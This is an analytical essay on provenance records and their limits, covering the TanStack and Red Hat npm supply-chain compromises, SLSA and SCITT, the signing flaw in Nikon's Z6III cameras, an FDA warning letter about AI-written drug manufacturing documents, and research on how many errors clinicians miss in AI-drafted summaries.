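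Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the planted files, and the malicious code in them took the build's identity token and used it to publish packages directly to npm. A second accepted change started another run with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

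The malware stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed it and used them to infect other projects' packages. It reached more than 170 packages. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't extend to customers' production systems.

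The malicious packages carried valid attestations. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces one of these attestations, which correctly lists TanStack's repository, the release workflow, the main branch and GitHub's own build machines. It also includes the address of the run that published the package.

Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, detected the malware with an automated scanner that examines new packages. In one package, the malicious version was 3.2 megabytes unpacked, compared with 0.87 megabytes for the clean one, and nearly all the difference came from a single file missing from the package's own list of contents. This evidence came from the package itself, not from the attestation.

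TanStack states that an outside researcher caught the attack within 20 minutes, but its own timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared and 24 minutes after the last. The postmortem also credits the report to two different people. Kurmi's account opened the original report, *Several npm latest releases are compromised* (ashishkurmi, 2026), which settles who filed it. TanStack published the postmortem on the day of the attack, so small errors like these are unsurprising, and comparing it with the original report is enough to correct them.

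### Was it Level 3?

Kurmi reported that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", the first documented case for a self-spreading program on npm. A week later Hartman repeated the claim for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, and cited StepSecurity and two other security companies, Wiz and Snyk. If the claim was right, the highest SLSA build level had failed to stop a fairly ordinary attack.

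In a blog post about the incident, the SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build service behind them met only Level 2. Level 3 includes three rules that the attack broke:

- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. The attacker's build did exactly that.
- A build must not have access to the service's signing secrets. The malicious code read the identity token, which was enough to get a signing certificate.
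- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one. The planted files carried over into the release.

SLSA's maintainers have an interest in showing that their framework didn't fail, but they seem to be right in this case. The specification requires isolation at Level 3, and TanStack's account describes a build service without it. Careful users could have known about this gap in advance, which answers the possible objection that Level 3 is useless as a guide because any service could lose that status as soon as someone breaks into it. npm's built-in provenance doesn't require isolation, and to reach Level 3, a project on GitHub currently has to run its build through a shared workflow that someone else maintains. Even then, the user has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

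Part of the confusion may arise because none of the attestation fields that Kurmi printed contains a build level. The level is a property of the build service, so readers have to look it up elsewhere, and they can easily assume that a valid attestation in SLSA's format meets SLSA's highest standard.

Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but the workflow would still have run a stranger's code, and an attacker could have used that in other ways, such as stealing publishing passwords.

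The accuracy of the attestations is also debatable. According to Kurmi, the malware assembled them itself, using the stolen token. It couldn't falsify the repository, workflow and branch in Sigstore's certificate, because the token fixed those, and the packages did come out of a run of the release workflow on the main branch. But the attestations would mislead most readers into concluding that the workflow's instructions had turned the code on that branch into the package, when in fact the workflow's own publishing step never ran. At Level 3, the build service has to generate or verify every field itself, which would leave malware less room to write its own description.

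### An "expected builder" rule and two failed runs

A user can set rules that go beyond checking for a valid signature. An "expected builder" rule accepts a package only if its attestation lists the build service, repository and workflow that the project normally uses. The rule blocks packages from an unfamiliar pipeline, but it would have accepted all 84 of TanStack's malicious versions because they came from the real one.

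A comparison with the build service's own list of runs would have exposed them. The malware broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs ended in failure:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| npm receives malicious packages | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ends in failure | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

npm therefore had new packages from runs that, according to GitHub, had never reached the publishing step. The attestation couldn't include the outcome because the run was still in progress when the malware signed it. It did include the address of the run, so anyone could have looked up the outcome a few seconds later. Standard tools for checking SLSA attestations don't do this.

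The SLSA post estimates that an alert for packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, which seems right. An alert at the end of the first run would have left about five and a half minutes before the next batch of packages. A program could have cancelled the second run in that time, though a person might well have been too slow. The post's suggestion that an alert could have cut the exposure by hours seems optimistic, since outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour. Much of the delay came afterwards, because npm doesn't let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove most of the files, and users could still install them in the meantime.

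The comparison worked only because the attacker carelessly broke the tests, which TanStack lists among the things it "got lucky on". If the tests had passed, the run would have succeeded and the normal publishing step would also have run, so an alert for failed runs would not have fired. The alert could also give a false alarm, for example when a workflow publishes a package correctly and then fails to post the announcement.

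A more precise check would verify which step of the workflow published the package. TanStack is considering something similar, because trusted publishing currently lets any code in the workflow get a token that can publish. But if the malicious code could also write the record of which step was running, the check would be no more reliable than the attestation, so the build service would have to keep that record where the build can't write to it.

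### The Red Hat branches

Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 packages from Red Hat, a large software company. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account. The packages again had valid provenance, but this time it contained a clue:

| Field in the attestation | A malicious TanStack package | A malicious Red Hat package |
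|---|---|---|
| Repository | TanStack/router | RedHatInsights/frontend-components |
| Workflow | release.yml | ci.yaml |
| Branch | main | oidc-61fff775 |

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an early analysis by a security company, explains where the odd branch name came from. Red Hat protected its main branch, so changes to it required a review. The attacker instead used the stolen account to create new branches, including the one in the table, which existed for about a second. Each new branch contained a counterfeit workflow with the same filename as the real one. GitHub ran the counterfeit workflow as soon as the branch appeared, and it published to npm.

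npm accepted the packages because trusted publishing doesn't check the branch. It checks the organisation, the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the project has chosen this option, the name of a GitHub "environment", a group of settings that can restrict publishing to certain branches. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat hadn't required an environment, since the uploads succeeded, but it hasn't seen the settings.

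A rule restricting releases to expected branches would have stopped these packages. If the project had set it through a GitHub environment, npm would have refused the uploads. If users had set it in their own software, the packages would have reached npm but failed the check on installation. Users would find this harder because they need to know which branches each project releases from, and some projects use a separate branch for each version. A list of permitted branches also only helps if the attacker can't edit it.

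The attackers could have responded to the rule by trying to get their code into the main branch. They would have had to fool a reviewer, which is slower and more visible than creating a branch that exists for a second. But a project with only one maintainer has nobody else to review changes, so whoever steals that maintainer's account can publish from the main branch. The rule also would not have protected TanStack's users, because the malicious packages there came from a run on the main branch.

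npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. It might have worked less well at TanStack, where a maintainer had just accepted two changes and could have taken the request for approval as routine. Projects have to switch it on themselves, and many probably won't.

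Later the same day, the compromised account began adding malware directly to other branches, where it would run when a developer opened the code in an editor or an AI coding tool. No rule about attestations could block this route, because it involves no package and therefore no attestation.

The two incidents also left different kinds of evidence about who had made the changes. Each change in a repository has an author field, but the person making the change can enter any name. In the TanStack attack, the field contained "claude" and a made-up email address, although Anthropic's model of that name didn't make the change. For the Red Hat incident, BoostSecurity relied on GitHub's activity records, which are much harder to falsify but identify only the account that logged in, not the person using it. The best sign that Red Hat's maintainer wasn't using the account was that it updated seven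 branches in four repositories within ten seconds, which suggests that a program was controlling it.

### Rebuilding a package from its source

All the checks so far rely on records of the original build. An independent party, called a rebuilder, can test the package more directly by building it again on its own machines and comparing the result with the original package byte by byte.

This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code and instructions always produce an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible because they insert the current time into the package, list files in an order that varies between machines, or use whichever version of a tool is newest. Developers can usually remove these differences by using a fixed date, file order and set of tool versions, though this can take a lot of work in a large project.

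If the two files match, the package is almost certainly what that source code and those instructions produce. To produce a match, an attacker who tampered with the original build would also have had to tamper with the rebuilder's machines in the same way. A match is therefore much better evidence than a signature, and it remains good evidence even if someone steals the project's signing credentials. For this reason, SLSA allows a build service to produce Level 2 provenance from a later reproducible build.

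If the files don't match, the mismatch alone doesn't show why. The original might contain malware, the rebuilder's machine might have been compromised, or the two builds might have written different dates into their files. Somebody has to look at the differences. An extra file of 2.3 megabytes that the source code doesn't account for is harder to dismiss than a changed date. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have lacked that file, because the rebuilder wouldn't have shared the poisoned cache. If it is unclear which builder is at fault, a third builder can help to decide.

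Rebuilding tests only the step from source code to package. If an attacker puts a backdoor in the source code, a faithful rebuild will include it and the files will match. The same happens if both builders use a malicious component from another project, or if someone has tampered with the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form that machines can run. A rebuilder could also be misled about which source to use. In the Red Hat attack, a rebuilder that followed the attestation to the throwaway branch and ran the counterfeit workflow there might well have produced the same malicious package. To avoid this, it would first have had to check whether a release should come from that branch.

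Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source Track to deal with malicious source code. It records how each change entered the repository, including whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the project's review requirements and which accounts took part. A user could then reject packages built from unreviewed code. But a record of approval doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

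Rebuilding also takes time, and malware that runs on installation can do its damage before the result is known. The SLSA post suggests that users could download packages from the rebuilder's own repository, which would keep them safe from problems in the project's original build. Someone would have to pay for the extra building, though.

An easier precaution is to wait before installing new versions. Hartman recommends pinning each package to an exact version and checking its hash against a known good copy. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the last clean version of most of the affected TanStack packages dated from 15 March, so a project that had pinned that version in March wouldn't have installed the malware in May. However, such a project also misses security fixes until someone updates the version. If everyone waited, there would be fewer early users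 to notice a problem, though automated scanners like StepSecurity's don't depend on them.

Few organisations could run all these checks on every package they use. SLSA therefore has a summary format, in which a verifier examines a package's attestations and publishes one signed verdict. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but the user has to trust the verifier's judgement.

### What a public log adds

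npm has removed the malicious Red Hat packages, and the attacker deleted the branches, but Sigstore's log still has entries for the builds. Anyone can look up the name of the throwaway branch and the exact version of the code. An attacker who signs through Sigstore therefore leaves evidence that is very hard to destroy.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since approved a general design for such logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (June 2026), describe how it works:

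1. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its components or the result of a security test.
2. The issuer, or someone acting for it, sends the statement to a transparency service, the organisation that runs the log.
3. The service checks the signature, the issuer's identity and the required fields, and applies any further rules it has published.
4. It adds the statement to a log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
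5. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

The receipt can be short because a log can use the same kind of hash tree as the recorder for AI agents described earlier. In the document's example, three hashes are enough to prove that a statement is in a log of eight statements. For a log of a million, a proof would need about twenty.

Auditors can replay the whole log to check that the service followed its own rules. They can also detect whether the service has shown different versions of the log to different people, which could otherwise let it deceive one customer without alerting the rest.

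The transparency service may check the contents of the statements, but the architecture doesn't require it to, and an issuer may encrypt them. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation and write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Two issuers can register contradictory statements about the same product and both get valid receipts, so the user has to decide whom to believe.

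The main argument for registering statements anyway is that it makes issuers accountable. A company that knows it can't withdraw a false statement has a reason to check its statements before signing them. This is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but it does little to deter an attacker using someone else's identity. The architecture is designed to prevent anyone from framing an issuer that keeps control of its keys and identity systems. TanStack lost that control for a few minutes, and the public record now permanently attributes 84 malicious packages to its release workflow.

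An issuer can correct a false statement by registering a new one about the same product, but the old one stays in the log. Users can check a receipt without contacting the service, so someone who has only the old statement and its receipt will find both valid. They will learn of the correction only if they look for later statements.

The log contains only the statements that issuers submit. Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust, so an issuer has to register whatever it wants users to rely on, but it has no such reason to register unfavorable results. A company that runs ten security tests can register results for only the nine that its product passed, and the log won't show that the tenth was run.

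## Cameras that sign their photographs

The company in that example could hold back its failed test because it chose which results to sign. A camera can sign every photograph as it takes it, before anyone has seen the picture, though the photographer can usually switch signing off. Such cameras appeal to news organisations because AI can now generate convincing pictures of events that never happened.

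### What a content credential contains

The signed record is called a content credential. Its format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. In the specification that C2PA (2026) published in January, the record attached to a file is a manifest with three parts:

- **Assertions** are single statements about the picture, such as which camera took it and where. One of them holds a hash of the image data, which ties the manifest to that picture.
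- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- **The signature** covers the claim. The camera makes it with a private key and includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of that key.

If someone edits the picture in software that supports the format, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. A screenshot usually doesn't keep any of the manifests, so a missing manifest doesn't show that a picture is fake.

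A program called a validator checks the hashes, the signature and the certificate. C2PA defines three results, each of which includes the one before:

| Result | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the manifest since the camera signed it, the certificate was in date, and no check found that its issuer had withdrawn it |
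| Trusted | The certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's list |

"Trusted" refers only to the signer's identity, which is a weaker claim than the word suggests. The specification leaves viewers to decide whether the assertions are true, and C2PA's principles rule out judging provenance data as "good" or "bad". Its glossary also defines "authenticity" narrowly, as covering facts that a validator can verify as free from tampering. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use "authenticity" to mean that a picture truthfully represents events. They complain that some of the format's promoters have overstated what it delivers.

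If a photograph of a flooded street has a trusted credential, the validator has established that a device with a particular certificate signed it. The viewer still has to infer that the camera took the picture, and then that the street really flooded. The first inference can fail, as it did with a Nikon camera in 2025.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new software that made the Z6III camera its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at photographers who need people to trust their work. According to *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, the credential can record the camera, the date and time, and the photographer.

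A week later, on 3 September, a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack announced that the camera could "apply C2PA credentials for photos it didn't take". He posted this as snapsy (2025) in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*. The photography site DPReview reported his findings the same day.

The flaw was in a mode that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera signed the combined picture even if one of the images came from a camera without credentials. In Horshack's first demonstration, most of the picture came from the other camera. Within weeks, he also made his own Z6III sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so the camera had not photographed it on a screen.

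The pug's credential had the right format, a genuine certificate, an intact signature and a matching hash. TanStack's build attestations gave correct details of a real run, but this credential identified an image as a photograph when no camera had taken it. The pug is obviously a joke, but a fake picture of a flood could have had an equally good credential, with nothing in the scene to arouse suspicion.

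*Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a similar weakness in signing software generally. The software can confirm that it received some pixels, but not that they came from the camera's sensor. The paper proposes encrypting the path from the sensor to a protected signing component, so that the component can detect data from elsewhere. A camera built this way should have refused to sign the pug, if the protection also covered combined exposures.

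Horshack found a second fault that caused omissions. The start time of the camera's certificate was in Greenwich Mean Time, but the camera read it as local time. In New York, which is four hours behind in summer, the camera would not have used a new certificate for its first four hours, and genuine photographs taken then would have had no credential.

### Nikon's response

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the company announced the next day that it was suspending the service. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

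The suspension alone hadn't stopped the signing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. Horshack still thought Nikon had done everything it could, short of fixing the flaw with a software update. The service was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

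Accounts differ on when Nikon withdrew the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues say November 2025, but PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's pictures failed validation when the validator checked for withdrawn certificates, so Nikon must have withdrawn at least his by then. The analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues, dated 23 April 2026, describes a tool that still accepted the certificate "over six months later", which fits September better than November.

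### What revocation does

Withdrawing a certificate before it expires is called revocation. The certificate authority can't recall the photographs, so it changes the certificate's status, which validators can look up. One certificate may cover thousands of photographs, and its status doesn't show which of them are false.

A trusted time-stamp can preserve some of the genuine signatures. The signing software sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. This proves that the signature existed by that time. The date from the camera's clock is much weaker evidence because the owner can set the clock to any date.

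Suppose a camera gets its certificate on 1 March, and a flaw like Nikon's becomes public on 1 June. The certificate authority must then choose the date from which the revocation applies. The table shows what happens if validators accept only photographs with a trusted time-stamp from before that date.

| Photograph | Trusted time-stamp | Revoked from 1 June | Revoked from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
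| Genuine flood, 10 April | 10 April | Accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine council meeting, 12 April | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| Forgery, 20 May | 20 May | Accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine fire, 8 June | 8 June | Rejected | Rejected |
| Forgery, 9 June, with the camera's clock set to 15 April | 9 June | Rejected | Rejected |

The time-stamp exposes forgeries that were backdated by turning back the clock. It can't expose the forgery of 20 May, because the flaw was there from the start and somebody found it before the public did. Revoking from 1 June lets that forgery through and also rejects two genuine pictures. Revoking from 1 March rejects every picture, forged or genuine. A date in between, such as 1 May, would be better because it keeps the genuine flood picture and rejects both forgeries. But to pick such a date, the authority would have to know when the forgeries began. The time-stamps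 don't reveal this, because they date forged and genuine photographs alike.

In its email, Nikon treated all photographs signed with the affected certificates alike. That was the cautious choice, but a photographer who had used the camera honestly in its first week lost the credentials on that work. To show that a picture was genuine, she would need other evidence, such as the frames she took just before and after it or someone else's photograph of the same event.

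C2PA's rules are more complicated than the one in the table. Signing software can save in the manifest a signed statement from the certificate authority that the certificate was good at the time. If the picture also has a matching time-stamp, a validator may accept this statement without checking with the authority again, so a forgery from May could pass even if the authority later backdated the revocation to 1 March. If the validator does check online, the specification requires the time-stamp to fall within the period covered by the new response, which is usually a few days. Read literally, this rule would reject the April flood picture if it were checked in July, although C2PA's stated aim is for time-stamped photographs to remain checkable indefinitely.

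Photographs without a time-stamp also become unverifiable when the certificate expires, even if nobody revokes it. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

### Checks that validators skip

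Revocation protects viewers only if their software looks up the certificate's status. C2PA makes this online lookup optional because it can reveal to an observer which picture somebody is viewing. The available validators skipped the lookup by default when Horshack tested them, so a manifest can count as "trusted" without any check on whether its certificate has been revoked.

Golaszewski and colleagues ran a picture signed by Horshack's Z6III through two validators that C2PA's certification programme lists as conforming. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, the other reported it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says the programme verifies that products follow the specification, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and that nobody examines the source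 code.

They recommend making the revocation check compulsory and favour having software download a complete list of revoked certificates, so that the check doesn't reveal which certificate the viewer is interested in. C2PA forbids signing software to use such lists, mainly because downloading them can take a long time. For a newspaper that checks a few hundred pictures a day, the delay seems a minor drawback.

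The time-stamps are also vulnerable, because nothing in the signed part of a manifest refers to them. An attacker can replace one without any warning from the validator. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the replacement should only make a picture look newer than it is. Even so, somebody who wanted to discredit the genuine flood picture in the example above could replace its April time-stamp with one from July, and validators would then reject the picture. C2PA adopted some of the analysis's suggestions in the January 2026 version of the specification, but Golaszewski and colleagues write that the April version addresses none of their remaining concerns.

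### A true credential on a misleading photograph

Even if engineers fixed all of this, the camera could still sign a misleading photograph. Someone could display an AI-generated flood on a large, sharp screen and photograph it, and the credential would correctly record that this camera took this photograph at this time. It would be just as accurate for a photograph of actors wading through water from an opened hydrant, or for a genuine flood picture that someone reuses with a false caption.

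Better cryptography wouldn't help here because the record is already true. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from several countries acknowledge in their guidance that C2PA doesn't prevent legitimate signers from signing misleading statements.

Supporters of signed photographs can reply that a camera could also measure depth. This can help distinguish a real street from an image of one on a screen, because the screen is flat and the parts of the street are at different distances. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a "3D verification technology" that can confirm that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not an image on a screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has now opened its service to individual photographers.

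This should make photographing a screen harder, but the evidence is Sony's own description, and there seems to be no independent test of the technology's error rate. False alarms are a particular concern because an honest photograph of a painting or a leaked document also has a flat subject. The actors at the hydrant are three-dimensional, so a depth check would pass them.

Location data can expose other deceptions. If a caption places a flood in Lisbon but the credential places the camera in Manila, an editor has good reason to ask questions. But the location is useful only if nobody can change it. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. Google's camera leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private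 details after taking a picture. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures so that a photographer could still delete the location without letting others falsify it. Even a correct location wouldn't expose a flood staged with actors in the place named in the caption.

Another check is to look for a watermark, an invisible signal that some AI image generators add to their pictures. If a picture has both a camera's credential and an AI generator's watermark, the two conflict. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, treats such a conflict as a concrete reason to investigate, though the conflict doesn't show which record is wrong. This check could have exposed an image like the pug if its generator had added a watermark that survived signing. A forger could avoid the check by using a generator that doesn't add one.

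Evidence from people and instruments that the photographer doesn't control is harder to fake. Lisbon's weather records, a river gauge and strangers' pictures of other streets could all contradict a false claim of a flood, and a forger would have to deceive or corrupt every one of them. This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurements of how many misleading photographs such evidence catches. The evidence's value also depends on what the witnesses saw. An editor would learn more from one person who saw the hydrant than from ten strangers who photographed the actors from the same pavement, even though all ten photographs would carry true credentials.

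## AI-written drug production records and the limits of human review

A drug inspector can visit the factory that a set of records describes. From 28 to 30 October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write some of the documents legally required of drug manufacturers. On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent the owner a warning letter, published as *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the FDA had never before cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI.

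### Master records and batch records

The firm had used AI to create specifications, procedures and master production records. A specification sets the standards for a product or ingredient, such as its strength, and a procedure describes how to do a task. A master production record is the recipe for a product, with its ingredients, quantities, steps and checks. These documents describe what should happen, while a batch record documents what happened when staff made one batch, including who weighed each ingredient, how much went in and the test results.

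Of these documents, only the batch record is a provenance or audit record. The FDA doesn't report that AI wrote any of Purolea's batch records, or that anyone invented an entry in one. It found that the firm's quality unit, which has to approve or reject each product, hadn't made sure anyone reviewed the batch records before the products went on sale. The letter doesn't quote the AI-written documents, so readers can't tell from it how many errors they contained.

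Reviewers can still miss a fault in the master record, because they check batch records against it. Suppose the master record for a skin cream leaves out a test for bacteria. The workers follow it exactly and fill in the batch record truthfully. The batch record passes a consistency check, but nobody has tested the cream for bacteria. Later batches will also go untested until someone corrects the master.

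Purolea had a gap like this in its knowledge of the law. It had distributed its products without process validation, which means using data to show that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. When the inspectors pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The letter doesn't record what the firm had asked the agent. Whatever it asked, rereading the agent's answers would not have revealed the gap to someone who didn't already know the rule.

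### Behind the paperwork

The inspection found insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several parts of the building. Opening the loading door exposed the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. A firm in such a building could still have excellent documents, and even a careful reading of them would not reveal these conditions.

The FDA also found that the firm had released its finished products without testing them for harmful microbes, and hadn't adequately tested the ingredients. A laboratory test normally leaves evidence that an inspector can ask to see, such as instrument printouts and sample labels. A firm that ran no tests would have to forge all of this evidence to hide the fact.

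The law also counts missing evidence against the manufacturer. The FDA didn't report finding microbes in any of Purolea's products. It didn't need to find any, because American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker's methods or controls fall short of the required standard. Because the manufacturer has a duty to test, a missing test result is informative, unlike the airline's missing receipt in the earlier booking example.

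An inspection has limits too, because a three-day visit in October can't show how clean the building was when staff made a particular batch the previous spring. Purolea stopped production, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market. The FDA asked the firm how it would verify that those products met their specifications, which nobody could do from the existing records.

### Suppliers' certificates

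A certificate of analysis is a supplier's statement of the test results for a delivery of an ingredient. It isn't an independent attestation, because the supplier has an interest in the sale. Purolea relied on these certificates without checking whether its suppliers' tests were reliable.

The regulation that the FDA cited lets manufacturers rely on certificates if they test each ingredient's identity themselves and establish the reliability of the supplier's other results by checking them at appropriate intervals. For example, a firm might confirm that every delivery of a syrup is the right substance, accept the supplier's figure for its purity, and repeat the purity test itself twice a year. If the certificate gives 99.6% and the firm's laboratory gets 99.5%, the firm has some reason to trust the next certificate, but if the laboratory gets 94%, the firm has to doubt the earlier certificates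 as well.

The periodic test checks the issuer rather than each record, which makes it affordable. It works well if the supplier treats all deliveries alike, but it could miss one bad delivery between tests, or a supplier that takes more care when it expects a check. The identity test on every delivery can catch some of these failures. For some ingredients, it includes a limit on a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings in several incidents around the world. (The FDA removed the contaminant's name from the public letter.) For those ingredients, the manufacturer therefore checks every delivery for the most dangerous fault and relies on periodic tests for the others.

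Buyers of AI products don't always take this much care. Ontario's auditor general examined how the province chose its approved AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. According to a summary of the audit by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the selection relied heavily on vendors' claims and didn't require a live demonstration. When staff from the health ministry and the provincial health agency later tested the 20 products, they found at least one problem in each. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine made up information or treatment suggestions and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The tests used simulated conversations, so the province could have run them just as easily before choosing the products.

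### Clearance by an authorised person

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help comply with the rules, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear anything the AI produces. The FDA doesn't object to AI drafting as such. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes an attorney who says the agency isn't against AI. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) interprets the FDA's warning letter as accepting AI drafts that go through normal quality controls.

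The requirement makes a particular person responsible for each document, and a competent reviewer should notice that process validation is missing. But Purolea's staff apparently didn't know about process validation, so a signature from one of them would have added little. The FDA also recommended that the firm hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

Even a competent reviewer will miss some errors. The most relevant evidence on how many they miss comes from medicine, where clinicians now routinely check and sign AI-drafted text.

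### How many errors reviewers catch

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of medical visits and hospital stays. With the full source next to each summary, the clinicians marked important source sentences that the summary had left out, and then corrected the summary. In about half of the reviews, chosen at random, software had already flagged likely omissions and inventions.

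| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinicians marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinicians marked or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Invented sentences that the clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without help, the clinicians missed about half of the omissions and left about half of the invented sentences unchanged. They also differed a lot, with one finding 70% of the omissions and another 20%.

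The 79.0% figure may overstate the benefit of the flags, because it counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags don't explain the difference for invented sentences either, since clinicians changed 51% of those the software flagged and 58% of those it missed.

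This study was small, and the three clinicians were among its authors. It used a language model to classify omissions, though in a separate check the model agreed with two clinicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The conditions were also fairly favorable, since a doctor at the end of a long clinic is unlikely to spend 11 minutes on each note with a transcript beside it, although remembering the visit would help her.

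Omissions are easier to catch when they disrupt the surrounding text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that were detectable from the report alone. They caught 61.8% on average, and individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%.

An invented statement can also be hard to spot if it is plausible. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a patient's records gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. That is a common reason, but it was false. According to the full record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worse. The reviewer caught the error by reading the full record, but someone who read only the summary would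 probably have approved it, much as peer reviewers passed papers with invented references. Clinicians weren't clearly more accurate, since the reviewers found 12 inaccuracies in their summaries and 11 in the AI-written ones.

Reviewers may not use the evidence even when they can see it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Classifying mammograms is different from checking a text, but the radiologists could see every image and many still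 followed the wrong suggestion.

There is also evidence that review works well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are probably easier to notice than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, while a language model's mistakes tend to come in fluent sentences. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits and found that clinicians edited medical orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses far more often than style. However, a count of edits can't show how many errors the clinicians missed.

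Software may help reviewers find omissions by listing facts in the source records that an AI-written document might have left out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software ranked possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged the top ten for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of these candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% for a rival method based on a language model. Both clinicians confirmed only 28.4%, so they disagreed on about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed.

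Such lists can get so long that the reviewer might as well read the whole source. Bedi and colleagues' software had to flag 62% of the source sentences to miss fewer than 15% of the omissions in summaries of hospital stays.

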